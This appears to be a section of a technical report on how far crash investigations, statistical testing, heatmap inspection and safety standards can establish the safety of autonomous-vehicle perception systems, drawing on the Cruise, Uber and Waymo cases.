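Exponent concluded that the missing "pedestrian" label did not affect what happened after the impact, because the software responded to any object other than a vehicle as it would to a person. The wrong position did affect what happened, so the dragging resulted from a perception fault and a map error, combined with a rule that let the car move again before anyone had checked what it had hit.

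*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) also identifies faults in prediction and planning. The robotaxi sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It also failed to treat her collision with the Nissan as a sign of danger. Exponent wrote that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to that collision, but also calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. Koopman reasonably concludes that the car could have stopped in time.

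The rule that pedestrians don't suddenly disappear would have triggered an alarm earlier. In Koopman's timeline, the software first lost track of the pedestrian 2.0 seconds before impact, which left 1.2 seconds to start braking. In a city, though, the same rule would trigger an alarm whenever someone walked behind a van. A more practical version might apply only if a moving vehicle had just reached the person's position, but few engineers would have thought of that condition before this crash.

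Visual inspection before the crash would probably not have revealed the fault. Replays of ordinary drives would have shown the same reliable tracking as the first 35 seconds, and Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. According to Cruise's later recall notice, quoted by the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, the fault could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. To find it, engineers would have had to stage a collision with a dummy in that position.

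Cruise's early account of the crash depended on which footage its staff had seen. For the first few hours, they had only a 14-second video that did not show the car dragging the pedestrian, and they drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had stopped completely right after the impact. The full 45-second video combined nine camera views, one of which showed the dragging.

### Waymo and the school buses

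In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or slowed for the bus but then set off again too soon. A software release that August had changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users, so the software could wrongly treat a waiting robotaxi as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. Because the fault was in prediction and planning, checking only whether the software had detected the bus would not have revealed it.

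Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, but the incidents continued. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one that involved a failed visual inspection. On a clear morning in January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

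The car acted correctly until the remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The preliminary report does not describe what the worker could see or how long the worker had to decide, so a poor image or inattention may have caused the mistake. A single case can't show how often remote workers make such mistakes, but it shows that a person can answer even a simple question about a picture incorrectly and that a vehicle may act on the answer.

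It is not yet clear whether perception faults contributed to the other incidents. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the Austin school district met to review data on "various light patterns and conditions", which weakly suggests that the cars had trouble recognizing the signals. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it identified occurred after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If the agency is right, Waymo's explanation, though specific and plausible, was either incomplete or led to an inadequate fix.

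Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 also concern scene understanding. In one, NHTSA warned that cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo plans to fix this with software that detects such zones, which suggests a gap in perception. In the other, NHTSA warned that cars might slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the software had detected something unusual, so the fault may lie in planning. The notices describe only what the cars did, which isn't enough to determine whether perception or planning was at fault.

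A collision can also happen when perception works well. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. If that account is accurate, a replay of the perception outputs would look fine. NHTSA is examining how the car was meant to behave near a school at drop-off time, which is a question about planning.

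### Replays and heatmaps

Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise reviewing the crash frame by frame in Webviz, a program that displays recorded sensor data, perception outputs, predictions and plans. Such a replay shows what the software reported and when, but not why, so it offers no explanation to test for faithfulness.

Investigators can also have a company run the recorded sensor data through different software. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes Uber doing this with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber reported that the new software classified the woman correctly from 88 meters away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Rerunning the data tests a repair more directly than a picture does. But Uber ran the software on only one scene, which its developers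 knew well. The software had also changed in other ways, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

Neither the NTSB's reports on Tempe nor the published parts of Exponent's review mention a heatmap, and no public crash investigation appears to have relied on one. The replays were enough to establish how the vehicles came to act as they did, but not why Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman.

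The NTSB writes that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not account for jaywalkers. But it also writes that the software could predict a crossing path for people it classified as pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The missing crosswalk therefore explains why the software predicted the wrong path better than it explains why the software misclassified her. If the classifier did depend on crosswalks, this would be a real case of the shortcut that an engineer might look for with a heatmap. A more reliable test would be to move her lidar points onto a crosswalk and run the classifier again.

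### How far a few crashes can be trusted

These cases became public because someone was hurt or a camera recorded a violation. If an engineer spots a changing label in a replay and fixes the software, no investigator reports it. The record therefore omits faults that engineers found by inspection and fixed, and unlike a fleet's crash rate, it can't show how common a fault is.

Companies also hold most of the data. NHTSA began its school-bus investigation after a media report of one incident, and then had to ask Waymo about others (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Exponent relied on information from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was accurate or complete. The published review also has long redactions. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that wrote the accompanying report on Cruise's conduct also represented Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that the report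 does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

The rules may look better in hindsight than they are, because anyone who knows the timeline of the Tempe crash can easily find a rule that would have raised an alarm. Whether Uber could have used that rule depends on how often it would have raised false alarms. At one per trip, it would have raised about 50,000 false alarms on that route before the crash, and Uber had suppressed emergency braking because of false alarms.

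## Statistical testing and what inspection can add to it

Crash investigations can show how a vehicle failed, but not how often it would fail in the same way. Developers estimate that frequency by statistical testing, counting failures over a sample of scenes or miles and calculating an upper bound on the failure rate. They can do this without understanding the network, but the calculation depends on assumptions about the sample, and road scenes violate several of them.

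### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability p of failing on every mile, regardless of what happened on other miles. The probability that it completes n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn). The tester wants to rule out every failure rate at which a clean run would have had a probability below 5%. The borderline rate satisfies

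e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 failure-free miles, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the vehicle fails less than once in 100 miles. This means that a vehicle with a failure rate of 1 in 100 miles or worse would pass such a test at most 5% of the time, not that the tested vehicle has a 95% probability of being that safe. A developer who tested 20 vehicles with a rate of exactly 1 in 100 miles should expect one to pass.

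In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to traffic deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that automated vehicles do no worse, a developer needs 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

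A single death during the test raises the constant from 3.0 to 4.7, and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

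*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies used a normal distribution in such estimates, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy hardly affects the estimate of 8.8 billion miles, which assumes 96 deaths, and the estimate of 275 million miles doesn't depend on a normal distribution. But the inaccuracy matters for a fleet that has had only a few fatal crashes.

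### What the driverless fleets' records support

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*. The company compares their crashes with police-reported human crashes in the same cities, excluding freeways and adjusting for where its cars drive most. It also adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes to the human count.

For an independent comparison at IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the crashes that met this standard, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

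| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any reported injury, through June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row reflects about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Three is a small count, but its upper 95% limit is only about nine. Other methods give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. There is now strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on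 the same kind of streets.

The evidence about pedestrians became strong only recently. Teoh and colleagues found one pedestrian crash in 50 million miles. Their confidence interval ran from 3% to 169% of the human rate, so the true rate could have been much lower than the human rate or higher than it. Waymo now reports seven pedestrian crashes with injuries over five times as many miles, where the human rate would have produced 93.

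It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, which by the 3/n rule shows only that the rate is below 6 per 100 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a total of 222 billion miles for human drivers in the same places. Those drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have a 33% chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo would need about 136 million miles without one to show that it does better. It has since driven twice that far, but it does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes and says it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result.

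These figures apply to one company, on surface streets, in cities with little snow. Other companies do not publish their mileage. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The counts also measure the performance of the whole vehicle, so a low crash rate doesn't tell us how often a perception model fails. If the camera model misses a pedestrian but the lidar detects her, no crash occurs and the miss does not appear in the crash record.

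### Assumptions that fail for perception

Developers measure a perception model's own failure rate by running it on images with known correct answers. Neighboring video frames are almost copies of one another, so they should not be counted as separate tests. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that frames less than a meter apart are highly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 meters. A car averaging 22 mph covers 10 meters in about a second, so an hour of video contains about 3,600 separate frames. If the model makes no errors in that hour, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,200, rather than the 1 in 36,000 obtained by counting all 108,000 frames. An engineer who cares about missed pedestrians should count people instead of frames. If the car passed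 60 people in that hour, the upper bound on the rate of missed pedestrians is 1 in 20.

Treating frames as independent can also make a detector look far more reliable than it is. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a detector that is right in 99% of frames and causes a crash only if it misses an obstacle for a full second, or 20 frames. If the errors are independent, the probability of such a miss is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. A detector that never detects people in dark coats, who make up 1% of obstacles, but always detects everything else is also right in 99% of frames, yet its probability of missing an obstacle for a full second is 1%.

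The test images may also come from different conditions than the vehicle will meet. Suppose a detector misses 0.2% of people on crosswalks and 1.8% of people elsewhere. If only 2% of the people in the test set are away from a crosswalk, the measured miss rate is 0.23%. If 30% of the people the vehicle meets are away from a crosswalk, the real rate is 0.68%, about three times as high. A larger test set with the same mixture would narrow the confidence interval around 0.23% without correcting this error.

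Software updates cause a further problem, because a failure-free record applies only to the version that was driven. Waymo drove roughly 90 million miles in four cities in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a single release would need about a year and a half to cover 275 million miles. Waymo pools its releases in the crash comparison, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but the pooled rate could hide a new release that is worse than its predecessors. An update can introduce a fault, as the release behind the school-bus incidents did.

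Average scores also treat all errors alike. One detector might miss 1% of pedestrians at first, all more than 60 meters away, and find them as the car gets closer. Another might miss only 0.5%, all within 15 meters. The second has the better score but is much more dangerous. Innes and Ramamoorthy avoid this problem by feeding a detector's errors into a simulated braking system and counting a failure only if the car comes within two meters of the vehicle ahead.

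### Networks that err together

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labeled frames it would take to show directly that a perception model is safe enough. They started from the death rate for human driving in Germany, required automated cars to be at least ten times safer, and allowed perception only part of the remaining risk. In the most favorable case, a developer would need 1.5 trillion frames, and labeling them by hand would cost about a third of Germany's gross domestic product. The safety factors are the researchers' guesses, but less demanding factors would still require an enormous number of frames. Automatic labeling would cost less, but the labeling program's errors would limit how low a failure rate the developer could demonstrate.

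Redundancy looks like a way out. If two networks each miss a pedestrian with probability p, and their errors are independent, both miss her with probability p². The developer then only has to show that each network is moderately reliable, and the 1.5 trillion frames shrink to about 52 million. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the probability that both networks fail is approximately

p_both ≈ ρp + p²

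If two networks each fail with probability p = 0.001 and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million cases. If their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, both fail together about 600 times in a million, so adding the second network prevents only about 40% of the failures that the first would have alone.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between the errors of two networks that recognized handwritten letters or small photographs. Changing a network's design or starting parameters made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters. Penalizing shared errors during training could reduce it to zero, but in preliminary experiments this made the individual networks worse.

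The experiments used small networks and easy tasks, so their figures don't apply to a vehicle. Different sensors should help more, and networks that viewed the same digit from different directions made fewer shared errors in the experiments. Still, a small correlation between the sensors' errors can remove much of the benefit of combining them. In the earlier example, where the camera misses 1% of pedestrians and the radar misses 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the share that both miss from 0.05% to 0.27%. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

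### Prior evidence and classes of input

The 3/n rule leaves out everything a developer knew before the test. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, considers this unrealistic because nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to expect it to be safe. He and his colleagues reworked RAND's problem to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence a developer already has.

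As a simplified example, suppose a new vehicle causes either 0.5 or 5 deaths per 100 million miles, and earlier evidence makes the developer 90% sure of the lower rate. It then drives 50 million miles without a death. A vehicle with the lower rate would do this 78% of the time, and one with the higher rate 8% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the developer's confidence rises to

0.9 × 0.78/(0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.08) ≈ 99%

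A sceptic who started at 50% would reach only 90%. Much less driving is now needed, but the conclusion depends heavily on the earlier evidence, which the developer has to justify. The method can also use an earlier release as evidence about its successor, if someone can defend how similar the two are. The mailing-list contributor admits that the calculation assumes nothing changes, and thinks it is mainly useful for exposing claims that would be too optimistic even if nothing did.

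Testers can also make better use of their images by dividing them into classes. If class k makes up a share w_k of what the vehicle will encounter, and the model fails on a share p_k of that class, the overall failure rate is

p = Σ w_k p_k

The tester can then examine rare classes as thoroughly as common ones and correct afterwards for how often each class occurs. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop such a method for networks that detect obstacles on railway lines. They derive the classes from a mathematical analysis of the trained network's layers, then test the network statistically to obtain a residual error probability with an upper confidence limit. Using the network's internal structure helps justify the claim that the tests have covered the whole network.

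In a separate risk calculation, they combine three camera modules, each with two channels, and find the result good enough for freight trains at up to 120 km/h. But they assume that the channels are independent, and measurements by Gottschalk's team make this doubtful for networks that do the same task.

### From a heatmap to a failure rate

All the methods above require someone to decide what to sample, and inspection can help with that. For example, the pedestrian detector above has miss rates of 0.2% on crosswalks and 1.8% elsewhere, but the engineer doesn't know these rates yet. All the counts in this example are invented.

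An inspector looks at 200 heatmaps of a pedestrian detector's correct detections and finds a bright patch on the crosswalk in 30 of them. The detector may rely on the stripes, or the heatmap method may mark any conspicuous object. To find out, she takes 1,000 images in which the detector found someone on a crosswalk and erases the stripes. As a control, she repaints an equally large area of plain road in the same images. The detector misses 40 of the people (4%) when the stripes are erased, compared with five in the control. It evidently depends on the stripes to some extent, but the 4% doesn't measure how often it would fail on the road, because no camera recorded these edited scenes.

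She therefore collects unedited recordings of 2,000 different people away from crosswalks and 2,000 on crosswalks, with similar distances, lighting and clothing. She counts a miss if the detector has not reported the person by the time the car would have to brake. The detector misses 36 people away from crosswalks and four on them. The miss rate away from crosswalks is 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.4% at 95% confidence. If 30% of the people on the vehicle's routes are away from crosswalks, the estimated overall miss rate is 0.68%.

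Without the suspicion, she might have picked 2,000 people at random from the original test set. Only about 40 of them would have been away from a crosswalk, and the detector would have missed an average of 0.7 of those 40, too few to notice. But an experienced engineer would probably test for jaywalkers without seeing a heatmap. Inspection is more valuable for cues that nobody would think to test for, such as the watermark on the horse pictures.

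If the developer retrains the detector, the engineer has to repeat the test with new people, because the old counts came from the previous network. She would need to test the new one on about 1,500 people away from crosswalks without a miss to show that the miss rate there is now below 0.2%.

Inspection can also identify groups of scenes to sample more heavily. Suppose the engineer suspects from the photographs of failures that the model misses people in dark clothing at dusk more often than other people. They make up 1% of encounters, but she fills half of her test with them. To estimate the overall miss rate, she multiplies each miss in this group by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each miss among the other people by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the group turns out to be no harder to detect, the estimate is still correct on average but less precise, because she has tested fewer of the other people.

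Innes and Ramamoorthy automate this for the simulated braking system. Their program learns which detection errors lead to crashes, produces them more often, and reweights the results to correct for the added errors. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the car never crashed. With the learned sampling, it crashed in 52 of 100 runs, and the estimated crash probability after reweighting was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A number that small depends entirely on the simulation. Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that simulated images needn't look real, as long as the simulated detector makes errors in the same situations as the real one. They therefore replaced the detector with a small model that predicts its errors from 14 values describing an obstacle's type, position, rotation and visibility. They acknowledge that these values leave out lighting and weather. The values also leave out clothing, so the simulation would treat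 20 consecutive misses of the same person in a dark coat as independent errors.

Inspection can suggest what to add to the error model. If heatmaps and edited images show that the detector relies on crosswalks, the error model needs an input for whether a crosswalk is present. Comparing heatmaps for real and synthetic images, as Safaei's team did, can also give a reason to doubt that a simulated failure rate applies to the road, but it can't provide a corrected rate.

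### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous shortcut, and that an inspector flags 60% of these models and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has a shortcut | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Model is sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 flagged models, 60 have a shortcut, so a flag raises the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 25%. That is a good reason to run a targeted test, although three out of four such tests would find no shortcut. Of the 760 models with a clean result, 40 have a shortcut, so a clean result lowers the probability to about 5%. This is mildly reassuring, but it still leaves one model in 19 with a shortcut.

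These percentages are assumptions, since the user studies did not test safety engineers. If the inspector flagged only 30% of the models with a shortcut, a flag would raise the probability to 14% and a clean result would lower it to 9%. If she flagged faulty and sound models equally often, her result would not change the probability. A second clean result from a colleague would help less than the first, because both would look at the same heatmaps and could overlook the same cue.

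The 5% and the 25% are each the probability that a model has a certain defect, not a failure rate. The harm depends on how often the defect causes failures on the road. One model with a shortcut might miss 2% of the people away from crosswalks, and another might miss 0.01%. A sound model can also miss people, for example because they are too far away or the lens is dirty. To estimate a failure rate from the inspection, the engineer would have to know how models with and without a shortcut perform on the road, and she can learn that only by counting failures.

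An inspection result could still inform the prior in a Bayesian calculation. A developer might start with slightly more confidence in a model if the inspection found no problems than if it found some. But this difference is small compared with what a few thousand well-chosen test scenes can add, and it is harder to defend.

### Outcomes or explanations

Only counting produces a failure rate, and for frequent kinds of crash in familiar conditions, a good crash record is convincing evidence even without an explanation of how the model works. No heatmap could outweigh a record of seven injured pedestrians where human drivers would have injured people in 93 crashes. Society already licenses human drivers without examining their brains, and insurers set premiums from claims. Smart Cities Dive reports that after the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of US state highway safety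 offices, argued that people should judge automated vehicles by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" instead of a single viral video. Waymo similarly argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars couldn't handle most of the difficult situations people face.

In Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality*, the safety consultancy exida proposes explaining the traffic situation instead of the algorithms. In its example, another car cuts in on a highway. Engineers model the physics of the situation, assign a probability distribution to each factor, such as the difference in speed, and simulate many cases to see how often people are hurt. Over the full range of conditions, exida could not rule out that the system was as dangerous as human drivers or worse. It could rule this out when it limited the most hazardous factors.

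An assessor can follow this reasoning without knowing anything about neural networks. But the simulation needs data on how the perception system performs in each condition, and exida had to use distributions based on experience because manufacturers would not release their fleet data. The company also warns about faults that affect the main system and its backup at once, for instance in scenes with low contrast. A shortcut that two networks learned from the same images would be such a fault, and engineers who ignored the networks might not think to test for it.

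Philip Koopman, who wrote the analysis of the Cruise crash, objects in a post in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion to judging safety by net failure rates alone. He points to risk hot spots, such as negligent driving or risk that shifts from one group of people to another. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 pedestrians over some distance, one of them in a wheelchair, and an automated fleet would injure 20, five of them in wheelchairs. Total injuries fall by 80%, but injuries to people in wheelchairs rise fivefold. Waymo's school bus incidents are a real example of a hot spot, because its cars repeatedly broke a rule that protects children even though its injury rate remained far below that of human drivers.

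Outcome records are also weak evidence about rare events, as the missing result for deaths shows, and they can become less relevant when conditions change. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet deployed, and Waymo still has too few freeway miles to include in its comparison. A new release has no crash record of its own when it enters service. Waymo therefore uses other tests and a safety case to decide whether a release is ready, and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards.

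These objections show that past outcomes are not enough, but it doesn't follow that heatmaps provide the missing evidence. For a hot spot, a new city or a new release, the most direct evidence before deployment is a test that samples the conditions in question. Explanations can help engineers choose those conditions, but they don't replace counting the failures.

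## What standards and certifiers accept as evidence

Developers also have to convince outsiders, such as an approval authority, an independent assessor or a carmaker that buys a supplier's detector. These outsiders usually judge the evidence against published standards. Most of these standards are voluntary, because ISO cannot force carmakers to follow them. But purchase contracts often require compliance, and after a crash a court may ask whether the company followed the standards.

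### What the main documents ask for

Under ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises (exposure), and how easily the driver can prevent harm (controllability). They use a table to convert the three ratings into a level from A (lowest) to D (highest), or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. Higher levels call for stricter development methods, but the standard sets no failure rate for software. It also hardly covers functional insufficiencies, where the system falls short without malfunctioning.

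*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the car mistakes a similar road next to the motorway for the motorway itself, it offers the feature where it isn't safe. This hazard was rated QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. But it needs further assessment under ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, because someone could be severely injured and the driver might not be able to prevent it.

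ISO 21448 requires developers to set a limit for the remaining risk and to derive measurable test targets from it. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of at most one undesired event per million kilometers. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this directly takes 3 million kilometers without an event. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), the standard also recommends analyzing the interpretability of machine learning software to show that its decisions are based on relevant data and not on artifacts. Developers can use the result of this analysis as a pass/fail criterion.

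Such an analysis should expose problems like a detector's reliance on crosswalk stripes, so this recommendation comes close to endorsing heatmap inspection. But passing that inspection is weak evidence of safety if the heatmaps don't accurately reflect what the detector relies on.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adds guidance for AI components to both standards. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers safety requirements, training data, verification and monitoring on the road, and it requires a new approval whenever the AI system changes. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues point out in *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) that an annex treats explainability as a safety-related property. The main text requires developers to identify AI errors and the faults and insufficiencies that cause them.

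In practice, developers may satisfy much of the specification with numbers. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm derive nine sample requirements for a module that checks whether the car is inside its operational design domain. None of the nine concerns explanations. One requires at least 99% of classifications to be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another sets a minimum of five outputs per second. At that rate, ten hours produce 180,000 classifications, so the 99% limit would allow 1,800 errors and the other limit only one. The two limits agree only if a long run of errors counts as one, so even a numerical requirement can be unclear to an assessor.

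The York guidance, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, has no legal force. Its process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Developers must always set requirements for performance and robustness. They may also include interpretability, a "soft constraint", if they can link it to a safety outcome. They must verify every requirement by testing, formal proof or both, and may add other methods if they justify them. The people who build the model must not see the verification data.

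For properties such as interpretability, the guidance suggests that experts evaluate the explanations. Its example is a system that maps the tissue of the eye as an intermediate step in diagnosing disease. Clinical staff would view the maps without the diagnosis to check that they can interpret them. This doesn't test whether the maps are faithful. The guidance also uses the rule that pedestrians don't suddenly disappear, so that a vehicle can ignore a gap of a few frames in which it fails to detect one.

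The later journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), still bases verification on tests and proofs. In its example, engineers add more and more artificial fog to images of road signs until the detector no longer meets its requirement. If that takes more fog than the vehicle should encounter, they can argue that the detector is robust enough. Paterson and colleagues admit that proof methods can't yet handle many of the large networks used in industry, which leaves testing as the main source of evidence.

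UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, write that the standard names specific problems of neural networks, such as adversarial images, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A developer could presumably include heatmaps in a safety case but would have to justify relying on them. ISO/IEC (2025) published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, but it covers AI systems in general.

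### Approval rules and the law

Vehicle approval rules, unlike standards, bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane. The manufacturer must describe the system's functions and control strategy to the approval authority, which audits the safety concept and tests the car's behavior. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 takes a similar approach to fully automated vehicles. Both regulations require tests and an explanation of the system's design, but not a heatmap or any other account of why a network reported a particular object. A broader UN draft regulation on automated driving, scheduled for a vote in June 2026, combines a safety case with audits and tests.

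National laws differ more. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for outcomes by requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, and NHTSA mostly steps in afterwards, through investigations and recalls such as those involving Waymo.

The EU's AI Act looks more like a legal demand for explanations, but it applies to cars only indirectly. Pavlitska and colleagues describe it as requiring transparency, robustness and human oversight in high-risk uses such as automated driving. However, the Act leaves motor vehicles to the approval rules, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when writing new ones. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National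 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze considered the "right to explanation" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation too general to set requirements for automated vehicles, and some legal scholars deny that the regulation contains such a right. Omeiza and Kunze also quote a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that automated decisions be explainable and that vehicles store key data from before, during and after an accident. The stored data would allow the kind of replay that investigators used in Tempe and San Francisco.

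### How a heatmap enters a safety case

Since no rule prescribes heatmaps, a developer who wants to use them has to argue for their relevance. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a template. The top claim is that the model is interpretable enough for a stated purpose. The developer supports it by arguing that the explanation method is right, that the right people receive the explanations at the right time and place, and that the format suits them.

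Suppose an engineer wants to use Grad-CAM maps to argue that her pedestrian detector doesn't depend on crosswalks. She has to show that reviewers receive the maps in time to block the release, and she has to present the maps in a form the reviewers can interpret. The hardest part is showing that Grad-CAM gives the right kind of information and that its maps are faithful enough to this detector.

Ward and Habli warn that explanations that closely match a model's outputs can still mislead people. Such explanations don't capture causes, they can change a lot after a slight change to the input, and several quite different ones may match the model equally well. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model, such as the results of erasing the stripes.

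Their worked example, the same eye-disease system, avoids the problem because one network draws the tissue map and a second network makes its diagnosis from that map alone. Clinicians can therefore be sure that the diagnosis depends on the map. The tiered driving design has the same advantage because the planner receives only the labeled scene. A heatmap lacks this advantage because a program calculates it separately and the detector never uses it.

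### Feature maps as counter-evidence

A look inside the network can also be used to challenge other evidence in a safety case. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, developed this idea at Bosch and the University of York. They begin with a contract for the detector. If an input i meets certain assumptions A, for example that street furniture hides part of a pedestrian, the output M(i) must meet a guarantee G, such as a correctly placed rectangle around her. No detector manages this every time, so the safety case claims that

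P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > r

where r is the required success rate on the road. The developer can't measure this probability for every possible input. She measures the score E(S) on a test set S and argues that

if E(S) > t, then P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > r

where t is the pass mark. For example, she might argue that a detector that finds 99% of the partly hidden people in the test set will find at least 98% of them on the road.

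The "if ... then" needs a supporting argument because it is not a law of logic. Burton and colleagues call this a confidence argument, and they mark the places in a safety case that need one as "assurance claim points". The developer has to show that the test set's images could expose the detector's faults and that they represent conditions on the road. She also has to show that the score correlates with performance on the road and that the result extends to situations nobody has thought of.

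Burton's team tried this on a small network trained to detect pedestrians in street images. They looked for feature maps that respond to the lower half of the body and chose ten. A feature map counted as active if its average value in the lower half of a person's bounding box was higher than its average over the whole image. The team then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. The ten maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the lower body was visible and in 5% to 25% when it was masked.

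The researchers conclude that an ordinary test set may not reveal a systematic weakness such as "undue focus on lower body when detecting pedestrians". The maps are therefore evidence against the claim that the test images can expose the detector's faults. If most people in those images have visible legs, a high score is only weak evidence that the detector will recognise someone standing behind a parked car.

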